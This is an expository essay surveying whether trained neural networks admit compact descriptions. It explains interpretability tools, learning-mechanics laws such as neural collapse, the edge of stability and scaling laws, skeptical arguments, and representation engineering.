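# Whether Trained Neural Networks Have Compact General Descriptions or Must Be Analysed Mechanism by Mechanism

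## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Programmers write a program that repeatedly makes small adjustments to these numbers until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. The resulting network can recognise objects in photographs, play Go or write prose. The program may fit on a few screens, but the network may hold billions of numbers, and a person reading through them would learn almost nothing about how it arrives at its answers.

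In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to look inside neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers disagree about how long a description of what a network has learned must be. Some hope that a few general principles will cover most of what matters inside a trained network. Others expect to find and describe its internal mechanisms one by one, roughly as biologists did with the parts of the cell.

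### How a network computes and learns

A simple network consists of layers of units called neurons. It receives a photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every number in the list by a separate weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. The weights stay fixed after training, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the input. A layer that turns 100 numbers into 50 has 5,000 weights and 50 activations.

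Training starts from random weights. The program runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The program repeats this update many times.

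In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list four ingredients of a learning system (architecture, data, task and learning rule). They point out that a researcher can inspect all four and record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view, complexity is the obstacle to understanding, because the ingredients interact nonlinearly and involve enormous numbers of variables at once.

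### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The stream begins as a learned code for the token. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original code and everything the earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

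The layers are either attention layers or MLP layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it copies from, and others determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues show that these two functions can be separated cleanly in the mathematics. MLP (short for "multilayer perceptron") layers consist of neurons like those described above and work on one token's stream at a time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings the information "Golden Gate" to the position of the word "Bridge", and an MLP layer combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

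Without either kind of layer, the model could only predict the next token from the present one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Anything beyond this comes from the layers. They all add their outputs to the same stream, so a component can influence any later component. Tracing which components affect which is therefore a large job in a model like GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 96 layers, and working out what those effects mean is a further one.

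### Features, circuits and mechanisms

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. In *Zoom In*, an essay that set out much of this vocabulary, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) propose that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no common property that would explain the response. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

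Neurons and features are different kinds of things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates components, the places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses. Researchers have to argue for a feature because, unlike a component, it isn't visible in the architecture.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head detector that draws on detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. For transformers, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats attention heads and MLP layers as the usual nodes, with the residual stream carrying information between them, and defines a circuit as a sparse part of that graph responsible for a given behaviour. A mechanism is a circuit together with an account of what it computes and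 how. The account can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reproduces what the network does, both in ordinary running and under interventions such as these edits. The search for features, circuits and the algorithms they implement is called mechanistic interpretability. Its practitioners have not yet agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description, as Simon and colleagues note, so any count of a network's mechanisms depends partly on convention.

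The tool that researchers have used most to look for features in large models is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second, auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. Given a list of activations a, it computes a coefficient cᵢ for each entry in a large learned dictionary of directions dᵢ, and rebuilds the activations as the sum â = Σ cᵢdᵢ. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

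The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero. λ controls the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of entries used. If this works, each input activates only a few entries, and a researcher can work out what an entry stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Even a seemingly small error term can mean a large loss of ability. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, an undated series of posts, Bushnaq estimated how much worse a language model performs when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces one layer's activations. He thought the model typically then predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This is a rough extrapolation and covers only the autoencoders he knew of. The same autoencoders could still have reported scores above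 90%, because the scores are measured against the loss when the activations are wiped out altogether. In an example from the same discussion, a model has a loss of 2, the autoencoder raises it to 3, and wiping out the activations raises it to 13. The autoencoder has "recovered" ten elevenths of the difference, or about 91%, even though going from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability.

Bushnaq also objects to the form of the sum. He imagines a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, which are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction, and others read "size". Either set of variables is enough to reconstruct the activations, but adding both sets counts everything twice, so no single dictionary's coefficients include all the variables that the circuits use.

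### Three things one might describe

"Can a trained network be described compactly?" runs together at least three questions, because there are three candidates for the thing described.

One possible compact description of a trained network is its training procedure. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. In a sense the code describes the trained network, because together with the training data and the random starting weights it determines the final weights, apart from small irregularities in the hardware. But the data may be vast, and the same code could train a network on photographs of cats or on X-rays, so the code alone specifies almost nothing about what a particular network has learned.

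A trained network also has aggregate properties, such as its average loss or the overall statistics of its weights. Some of these follow simple laws. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, so a formula with a few constants can cover models of very different sizes. That formula doesn't describe how any one of the models completes a sentence about Paris. Simon and colleagues openly accept this limit. They want a theory that mostly describes "coarse aggregate statistics", and they compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world.

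The remaining candidate is the particular computation, meaning how a given network gets from a given input to its output. Olah and colleagues seek this when they trace a curve detector back through its weights.

Distinguishing these terms resolves some of the disagreement. Simon and colleagues say that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that it may be impossible to meaningfully understand a network trained on a complex task. Both could be right, because the promised theory is chiefly about training and aggregates, while Lillicrap and Kording's suspicion is about the computation.

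Lillicrap and Kording come closer to disagreeing with Olah and colleagues, since both discuss the computation inside networks that recognise images, but they still make different claims. Olah and colleagues report that the parts they examined were understandable after thousands of hours of study. A network could be understandable in every part and still need a very long description to cover all of them.

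The three candidates are not independent, either. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether training implicitly minimises some measure of a function's complexity. If it does, a short principle about training would also limit how complicated the resulting computation can be.

### What "compact" means

A short account is easy to produce if it may be wrong. A useful measure has to charge for mistakes, and description length does so:

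total length = L(account) + L(errors given the account)

L counts bits. The first term is the length of the account, and the second is the length of the corrections that someone with the account would still need to recover exactly what it describes. This is the idea behind the minimum description length principle, under which the explanation with the shorter description is better, other things equal. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the principle to sparse autoencoders.

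Addition modulo 113 is a good test case. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, much as hours wrap round on a clock. A complete answer table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 possibilities and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so the table takes roughly 87,000 bits. In a common programming language the rule is `(a + b) % 113`, which is thirteen characters, or 104 bits at eight bits a character. It gives every entry correctly, so no extra bits are needed to fix errors. The 104-bit figure assumes the reader knows the language. Another language would change it somewhat, but by far less than 87,000 bits.

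Some descriptions fall in between. A description that uses only the fact that a + b equals b + a can leave out nearly half the table and takes about 44,000 bits.

Now suppose that a network gives the correct sum except in 128 scattered cells, one per cent of the table. The account must then add to the rule the location of each exception (log₂ 12,769 ≈ 13.64 bits) and the network's answer there (6.82 bits). At about 20.5 bits each, the exceptions take about 2,600 bits. The whole account is still about thirty times shorter than the table, but exceptions make up around 96% of it. If a third of the cells were exceptions, an account that listed them this way would be no shorter than the table, although a more efficient code could stay shorter with even more exceptions.

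Exceptions can also follow a pattern. If the network instead answered 0 for all 225 pairs that include the number 7, listing them would take about 4,600 bits, but one clause added to the rule would cover them all. We have to examine a network to find out whether its departures from a simple rule follow rules of their own, and much of the disagreement over language models is about whether they do.

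This example measures only what the network outputs. A network that had memorised the entire table would fit the one-line rule perfectly, and no test of its answers could tell it from one that calculates. An account of the computation has to get the activations right too, and the effects of changing them. (Small networks trained on such tasks often work with sines and cosines, which nobody would guess from the line of code.)

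What to count towards a description's length is also a choice. In *Interpretability as Compression*, the autoencoder's dictionary adds almost nothing to the total, because its length is spread over a very large number of activations. That is reasonable when the aim is to transmit activations in few bits. But the dictionary is a large part of what there is to know about the network, and Bushnaq mentions one with 16 million entries. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead try to split the network's weights into mechanisms in a way that minimises a "mechanistic description length". AXRP's podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) discusses another option, which is to turn the explanation into a proof about the network's performance, then judge it by the proof's length and the tightness of its bound. That test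 penalises an explanation that is short to state but takes a great deal of calculation to apply.

### The four positions

Simon and colleagues expect a small set of mathematical laws, which they call learning mechanics, to explain training and its aggregate results. Lillicrap and Kording hold that, for now at least, only the procedure that produces a network has a compact description, because most of what the network learns comes from a complicated world and can't be compressed. Olah and colleagues rely on features and circuits that researchers find and check one at a time. The remaining view is that the question has no single answer, because how orderly a network becomes depends on training choices such as the starting weights, the architecture and penalties on large weights.

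They disagree about how small networks compute, whether separately trained networks develop the same internals, and whether mechanisms can be separated cleanly enough to study individually. They also disagree about whether language models rely on general algorithms or on many special rules, and about how much regularisation (training penalties that favour simpler solutions), initialisation, architecture and scale can shift the balance.

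## The case for a compact theory of trained networks

Simon, Kunin and their twelve co-authors planned their paper during a week-long retreat in the Berkshires. Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, published an interview with the two lead authors alongside the paper. In it, they recall filling whiteboards with advice for young researchers, such as to look for toy models and to take limits. They then noticed that each piece of advice had already led to successes, and they turned the advice into five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging.

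The name "learning mechanics" comes from treating training as movement. A network with a million weights is a point in a space of a million dimensions, and each update moves the point. Simon and colleagues compare the gradient to a force, and the end of training to an object coming to rest at the bottom of a valley. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following any one molecule, and proponents of the theory hope to describe a network by a few such quantities without following each weight.

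Several kinds of evidence suggest that trained networks may have a compact theory. Theorists can exactly solve the training of some simplified networks. The equations also become simpler in certain limits, especially that of infinitely many neurons. Some measurements on real networks follow short empirical laws. Theorists have also made progress with hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. For example, doubling both the step size and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, often leaves the path of the weights nearly unchanged. Finally, networks with different designs and data often behave alike. Simon and colleagues reason that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems share, so it should be simpler to describe than any one of them.

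They set seven requirements for the theory. It should be fundamental, starting from a first-principles description of training, and mathematical, making quantitative and unambiguous claims. It should be predictive, so that simple experiments can check it, and comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture. It should be intuitive, useful to engineers, and explicit about where it breaks down. The known laws of trained networks meet these requirements very unevenly.

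### Neural collapse

The most geometric of the laws concerns the last layers of an image classifier. The last hidden layer turns each image into a list of activations. A final linear classifier multiplies this list by one row of weights per class, adds a constant for each class, and chooses the class with the highest score. The network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training images, so training could leave these activations and weights in an arbitrary arrangement.

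In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found a regular pattern. They trained three well-known architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They trained 480 networks to try different step sizes, and kept the most accurate one for each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage because the network can become more confident in its correct answers.

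During this last phase, the activations for all training images of one class converge on their mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means approach equal lengths, and the angles between them approach the widest equal angles possible. Each row of classifier weights comes to point along the mean of its own class. The classifier then in effect picks the class with the nearest mean, and Papyan and colleagues found that this rule agreed with the network increasingly often on new images too.

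Some school algebra gives the angle. Scale the C centred means to length 1. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. That squared length consists of C ones plus C(C − 1) copies of the cosine between two different means:

C + C(C − 1) cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees. With a thousand classes, the means are almost at right angles to each other.

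This law has been derived as well as measured. Papyan and colleagues proved that the clustering and equal spacing imply the other two properties if the final classifier is optimal for its activations in a precisely defined sense. According to Simon and colleagues, later theorists explained the equal spacing as the arrangement that minimises the usual classification loss when training includes a little weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero.

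The law shortens the description of the classifier's weights far more than that of the class means. With ten classes and a last layer of 512 activations, the classifier has 5,120 weights, and anyone who knows the class means can write down all of these weights with one further number, the scale. The centred means take 4,608 numbers to state, and the law saves only 44 of them, by reducing the 45 that fix the means' lengths and angles to one. It doesn't determine the orientation of the figure the means form, and it doesn't cover the weights in the earlier layers, which map a photograph of a cat to the mean for the cat class.

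The figure also contains no information about what the classes are. In the limit, "cat" is exactly as far from "dog" as it is from "truck", and shuffling the names of the corners would not change the geometry. Nor is the figure a reliable sign of a good classifier. At the end of training, ResNet trained on handwritten digits classified 99.71% of new images correctly, while VGG trained on a reduced ImageNet classified only 50.12% correctly. Papyan and colleagues report that accuracy on new images improved during the final phase, but the median gain was only about a third of a percentage point, and accuracy fell in three of the 21 cases, two of which were ImageNet networks.

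The law also has conditions that language models generally don't meet. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) points out that a perfect figure of this kind requires the number of classes to be at most the number of dimensions plus one, and training to continue past zero error. A language model's classes are the possible next tokens, which usually far outnumber the dimensions in its residual stream. It also can't reach zero error, because the same words can have different continuations in different documents.

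### The neural feature ansatz

A second law applies at the other end of the network. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) Radhakrishnan and co-authors proposed it in 2024, and Simon and colleagues state it as

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ]

W₁ is the table of first-layer weights, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, such as a pixel. The left side is its Gram matrix, which has an entry for each pair of pixels. The diagonal entry for a pixel is the sum of the squared weights on that pixel, so it measures how strongly the first layer responds to it. On the right side, f is the whole trained network, ∇ₓf is the rate at which its output changes as each pixel changes, and E is an average over the data. Here the diagonal entry for a pixel is the average squared sensitivity of the output to that pixel. The relation means that the first layer responds most strongly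 to the inputs, and combinations of inputs, that most affect the network's output.

Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact" but say it is often strikingly accurate about the top eigenvectors of the left-hand matrix, which are the input patterns the first layer responds to most strongly. They do not quantify the agreement. Similar rules hold at deeper layers, and the theoretical explanations so far are only partial.

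The ansatz identifies which features of the input a network uses, but not what it computes from them. Suppose that a network's output depends only on the difference between two pixels, x₁ − x₂. Its gradient then always points along (1, −1), and the ansatz correctly implies that the first layer responds to the difference and ignores the sum. But the output could be the square of the difference, its sine or some irregular function without a name, and the right-hand side of the ansatz would be the same up to a constant factor.

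Another limitation is that f appears on the right side, so one needs the trained network to evaluate the formula. The rule relates two properties of that network and can't, by itself, predict either from the data. Many different sets of first-layer weights share the same Gram matrix, so even if the match were perfect, a researcher couldn't use it to work out which neuron detects what.

### The edge of stability

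The sharpness of the loss at a given setting of the weights is its curvature in the direction where it curves most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). Cohen and co-authors measured sharpness in 2021 while training three architectures to classify CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They computed every gradient on the full training set and repeated the experiment with different step sizes. Simon and colleagues show that the sharpness rose for a while and then hovered at or just above 2/η, where η is the step size.

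The threshold of 2/η can be derived by taking the loss along one direction to be ½λx², a bowl with curvature λ. The gradient is λx, so one update with step size η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. Each update brings x closer to the minimum if λ is below 2/η, but overshoots by more than the last if λ is above it. For a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200.

If the loss landscape were a perfect bowl, the weights would diverge beyond that point. Real loss landscapes are not perfect bowls, and Damian and co-authors showed that growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Cohen and others later separated the weights' motion into a smooth path and the oscillations around it. For several training methods, they found that gradient descent in very small steps, with an added penalty on curvature, closely matches the smooth path. This is probably the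 best support for the word "mechanics", because theorists have a law, a reason for it, and a quantitative prediction of how the weights of realistic networks move.

It holds most clearly when every step uses all the data. Engineers normally use small random batches and more complicated update rules, and Simon and colleagues say it has not yet been fully extended to these. They also have no quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

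The value 2/η reveals little about a trained network because it depends only on the step size. A bird classifier and a tumour classifier could both end up at the same value. Sharpness would be more informative if flat regions reliably contained functions that work well on new data, as many researchers have supposed. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response from someone working in the field, doubts this and guesses that flatness stands in for some more fundamental property of the solution, which nobody has yet identified.

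Other laws of motion follow from symmetry. If a neuron replaces negative totals with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change what the network computes. Because of this symmetry, the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant when training proceeds in infinitely small steps. In ordinary training this quantity changes slightly, in ways that theorists can predict. Such laws connect the final weights to the initial ones, but they are the same whatever the network has learned.

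### Scaling laws

The best-known empirical law is the power law that relates a model's loss to its size. Within a family of architectures, Simon and colleagues write, the loss on new data also follows a power law in the amount of training data and in the computing power used. For size alone, when data and computing power are plentiful, the simplest form is

L(N) ≈ A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If α were 0.1, for instance, a network with ten times as many weights would have its loss divided by 10^0.1, or about 1.26, and this would be true whether one started from a million weights or a billion.

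Engineers can use the law to decide how to allocate a computing budget before an expensive training run. Of the seven requirements, it does well on prediction but poorly on first principles, because nobody can yet calculate α reliably from a description of the data and the network. Proposed explanations appeal to the number of dimensions along which the data vary, to superposition, or to a power law in how often different skills are needed (the "quanta" explanation). The measured exponents aren't the simple fractions that elementary arguments about dimension would yield.

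A loss curve alone can't show whether a network has a compact description, because very different networks could produce the same curve. *thoughts on learning mechanics* mentions the possibility that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, each the sudden acquisition of one concrete ability. A network that learned this way might need an enormous description, with an entry for every ability, while one that gradually refined a handful of general principles might need only a short one. A theory that correctly predicted the curve's exponent, α, might distinguish between the two. *thoughts on learning mechanics* notes that this single number reflects everything about the data, the architecture and the training method.

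We also shouldn't take the laws above as typical of networks, because they are the successes from a much longer list of things researchers could measure. Simon and colleagues concede that most aggregate statistics do not obey a simple and general law, "or at least don't seem to until plotted against the right quantity". That qualification may well be true, and physics has such cases, but it is difficult to refute because there is always another quantity to try.

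### Infinite width and the Discretization Hypothesis

The laws so far are mostly observations that still lack a theory. Work on infinite networks starts from the mathematics instead. Physicists derive the ideal gas law by supposing that a gas has infinitely many particles, and the law is accurate for a roomful of air. Deep learning theorists similarly let the width of a network, the number of neurons in each layer, go to infinity. They can then describe the neurons collectively, by the proportion that have weights of each kind, rather than one by one.

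The starting weights have to shrink as the width grows, or the activations would become infinite. How fast they shrink affects how the network learns. If theorists divide the final-layer weights by the square root of the width, training is "lazy", and the internal activations barely change. If they divide by the width, the weights have to move further to have the same effect, so training is "rich" and the network learns features. The lazy case is easier to analyse mathematically, but it leaves out most of what makes real networks interesting.

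Simon and colleagues call an assumption behind much of this work the Discretization Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a real network is a coarse version of an infinite one, much as a weather forecast uses a coarse version of the atmosphere. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells because no computer can handle a continuous one, and smaller cells bring the calculation closer to the true equations. In a network, width and depth take the place of space and time. Under this hypothesis, a network's finite size typically makes its performance worse, and the only benefit is saving data, time, memory and computing power.

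If this is right, it strengthens the case for a compact description. A theorist could write equations for the infinite network and treat the peculiarities of any actual network as small deviations from it. Superposition would presumably be one of these peculiarities, since a layer of unlimited width has enough dimensions for all its features.

According to Simon and colleagues, falsifying the hypothesis would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that can't be had in any other way. This would be hard to show. Even if narrow networks regularly discovered general rules that wide networks missed, a defender could reply that the right penalty on the weights would make the wide networks find the rules too, and a critic would have to rule out every such penalty. Simon and colleagues also admit that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise, let alone proved it.

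It is also unclear which infinite network real networks approximate. As the number of layers grows, one can scale down each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. Simon and colleagues report that transformers in these two limits reach qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't yet clear which limit matters more. If the width goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit all its training data perfectly and the scaling law across model sizes disappears, so theorists probably need to grow the data and the network together at a fixed ratio. The infinite network is still far simpler than a real one, but because it depends on these choices, it is less of a single object than the hypothesis suggests.

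### Contact with practice

The main practical result of this work is a method called µTransfer. The best step size for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and repeated trials on the large one cost too much. Theorists used the mathematics of the rich limit to work out how the step size and starting weights should change with width so that training behaves the same way at every size. Engineers can then tune a small network and carry its settings over to a large one. Simon, speaking to Imbue, compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if you know how stresses change with size. He says that companies used the method widely during the period of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it has since become part of how people think about building larger models.

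*Quick Paper Review*, a response on LessWrong, gives this work less credit. The reviewer accepts µTransfer as the notable exception in a field that has mostly explained known results after the fact. But people can also find such rules by trial or from a toy model, and engineers had told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not been useful for large language models. Simon's account and the reviewer's both rest on what people in the industry say, so neither settles the matter. Simon and colleagues expect a full theory of language models to take considerable time, and for now they offer "local theories" of parts of the process.

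A commenter on the review argues instead that good theories of learning exist, and that if they still can't explain frontier models, most of the complexity is probably in the data. A 2016 experiment supports part of this argument. In *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, the same reviewer describes how Zhang and co-authors trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. One of the networks learned 95.2% of its random ImageNet labels. The same type of network, trained by the same method, does well on new images when the labels are real. So no measure of simplicity that depends only on the architecture and the training method can explain why networks work on new data.

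The reviewer only partly agrees with the commenter. A rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is needed alongside a theory of learning. *thoughts on learning mechanics* reports finding no satisfying theory of data so far. Its closest candidate is a model in which the answer depends on a single direction in the input, as in the two-pixel example above. That model is far from describing English prose, and a theory of trained networks that had to include a theory of everything people write about might not be compact.

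### Physics and biology

The reviewer's other complaint is that learning mechanics is not ambitious enough. According to *Quick Paper Review*, it offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, and so could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. In the discussion below *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, the reviewer adds that the field has reduced its ambitions so far "as to be uninteresting".

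One commenter defended the theorists by comparing them to physicists before the Second World War who wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the earth. No single tool those physicists had explained much about the sun, but the commenter argued that giving up on the tools for that reason would have been a mistake. The reviewer replied that the physicists already knew the sun's composition and the source of its energy. Deep learning has scaling laws, which the reviewer likened to the known relation between a star's mass and its brightness, but researchers have only a rudimentary idea of how training produces a capable system. After more reading and conversation, the reviewer said they had become slightly more positive, at least about the work on infinite networks that learn features.

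Simon and colleagues would accept most of the complaint about particular algorithms, since they leave the study of those algorithms to other fields. They propose that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of models' capabilities, personalities and goals a kind of psychology. In the interview, Simon says it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

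The paper's reason for the division weakens the case for a compact account of the computation. It argues that functions with a human meaning are hard to describe mathematically. Its example is a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, and it says the difficulty of writing such a formula is why people invented deep learning. If no short formula exists for the task, a network that performs it well can't have a short complete description either, because that description would be such a formula.

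A general theory could still help researchers who study individual mechanisms. They usually assume that features are directions in activation space, that each circuit occupies a limited set of components, that only a few features are active on a given input, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues want to find out when these assumptions hold, and to derive them from the training process and the statistics of the data. If they succeeded, researchers would know what form mechanisms take before finding any, though they would still have to discover what each one does.

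## The case that only the learning procedure is compact

Simon and colleagues leave the study of the algorithms inside particular networks to other fields. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any field will find a short account of those algorithms, at least for networks trained on complex tasks. They argue that a person can keep only a small amount of information in mind, so an account has to be compact for someone to understand it.

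Proponents compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet three rules are enough to describe good play. The rules of Go are also short, but nobody has reduced strong play to such a list. Go players study for years, and much of what they learn is about particular shapes on the board.

According to this argument, a trained network's ability to recognise dogs, chairs and traffic lights comes from its examples, since an untrained network recognises nothing. Those examples come from a world with a great many kinds of thing, each with its own look. If that detail has no short summary, a network that has absorbed it has none either. The architecture, the loss and the learning rule contain none of the detail, so their descriptions can stay short. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would do better to study how brains develop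 and learn than to catalogue the results.

Proponents of learning mechanics can reply with a comparison they favour, between a network and a gas. Lillicrap and Kording reject it because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable and weights are not. In their example of a balloon, averaging over the gas molecules loses nothing that anyone wants to know about the balloon. But what a network has learned about dogs depends on which weight has which value, and averaging over the weights loses that information.

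Go is an awkward example for this argument, though. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, so the detail in its network did not come from a complicated world. Perfect play also has a short description, because a few lines of code that searched every possible continuation would in principle achieve it, but that description is useless because the search would never finish. A network may be hard to summarise because it has stored many unrelated facts, or because it contains the results of a long calculation with no known shortcut. Lillicrap and Kording's premise about the world covers only the stored facts.

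Whether the procedure is compact also depends on whether its description includes the training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report that the weights of one language model with 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes, and its training text about 7 terabytes. Specifying this model through its training would therefore require the code plus about 200 times as much data as the model itself contains. Lillicrap and Kording could answer that they want to explain how such networks come to know things, and that anyone can observe the world the data come from, which is a good defence of the procedure as an account of learning.

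### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a related argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but an explanation people can use should ideally fit in short-term memory, which they put at less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. That would mean shrinking the model by a factor of a billion. They argue that if this were possible, the model itself could probably be made far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system in the first place. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that no simple rule can recognise pedestrians, which is roughly what Simon and colleagues say about telling dogs from cats.

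They expect any compression to lose the edge cases. On their account, much of a model's complexity deals with situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the situations in which something goes wrong. In terms of description length, a short account might cover the typical cases, but the list of corrections for the rare ones would be long, and a safety engineer would need those corrections most.

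Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people can't explain many of their own decisions. A driver who picks one parking space over the next may be unable to say why, because countless small influences tipped the choice. They think frontier models are similar, and that researchers are only assuming these models contain steps a human could grasp. Weather forecasters and psychologists study regularities at a higher level than molecules or single neurons, and the essay recommends that researchers do the same with AI.

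The essay also cites the record of interpretability research, which it considers close to worthless so far. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished in another dataset. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed in one test when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. The essay adds disappointing results from sparse autoencoders and from a long study of the language model Chinchilla. But some of these are failures of methods other than mechanistic interpretability. Saliency maps don't identify circuits, and a 2023 paper that Hendrycks himself co-wrote lists both them and pictures of what activates single neurons separately from mechanistic interpretability.

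The size argument is weaker than it looks, because understanding something doesn't require a description that fits in a paragraph. Doctors understand anatomy without keeping a whole textbook in short-term memory, because they can look up the parts they need. Hinton's remark is about a rule that could replace the network by finding pedestrians in every image. An explanation of why the network found a pedestrian in one particular image could be much shorter, for example that detectors for legs and for an upright outline were both active. This explanation would leave out how the detectors work, but a researcher could study them separately.

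Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that if the explanation of each image draws on different detectors and exceptions, a million short explanations still don't add up to an understanding of the model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the general worry that faithful explanations grow along with the system until they are useless to us. That worry depends on how fast explanations grow, which the size of the weight file doesn't establish. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that there is any fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding, at least where neuroscientists use networks as models of the brain.

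### Representation engineering

Unlike Lillicrap and Kording, Hendrycks and Hiscott think the inside of a trained network has regularities worth describing. They propose representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit and mostly ignores the circuits that produce them. Zou, Phan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, set out this approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023).

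To find the pattern for a concept such as truthfulness, a researcher collects short texts that differ in how truthful they are. The researcher gives the model each one in a template, with an instruction to consider how truthful the text is. For a behaviour such as honesty, the researcher instead gives the model the same instruction twice, once with a prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to be dishonest.

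The researcher then runs the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token, where the model is about to answer. The researcher subtracts the activations of one text from those of another to get a list of differences. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Zou and colleagues call this direction the reading vector, v, and say that 5 to 128 texts are typically enough to find it.

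Reading the concept in a new text takes one multiplication. If R is the list of activations, the score is R · v, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Steering uses the same vector to change the model's behaviour while it runs:

R′ = R + λv

A positive λ pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. To remove the concept altogether, the researcher subtracts whatever part of R lies along v:

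R′ = R − (R · v / ‖v‖²) v

If there are only two activations, with R = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), the score is 3. Adding 2v gives (5, 1), and removing the concept gives (0, 1). Neither operation changes anything outside the chosen direction.

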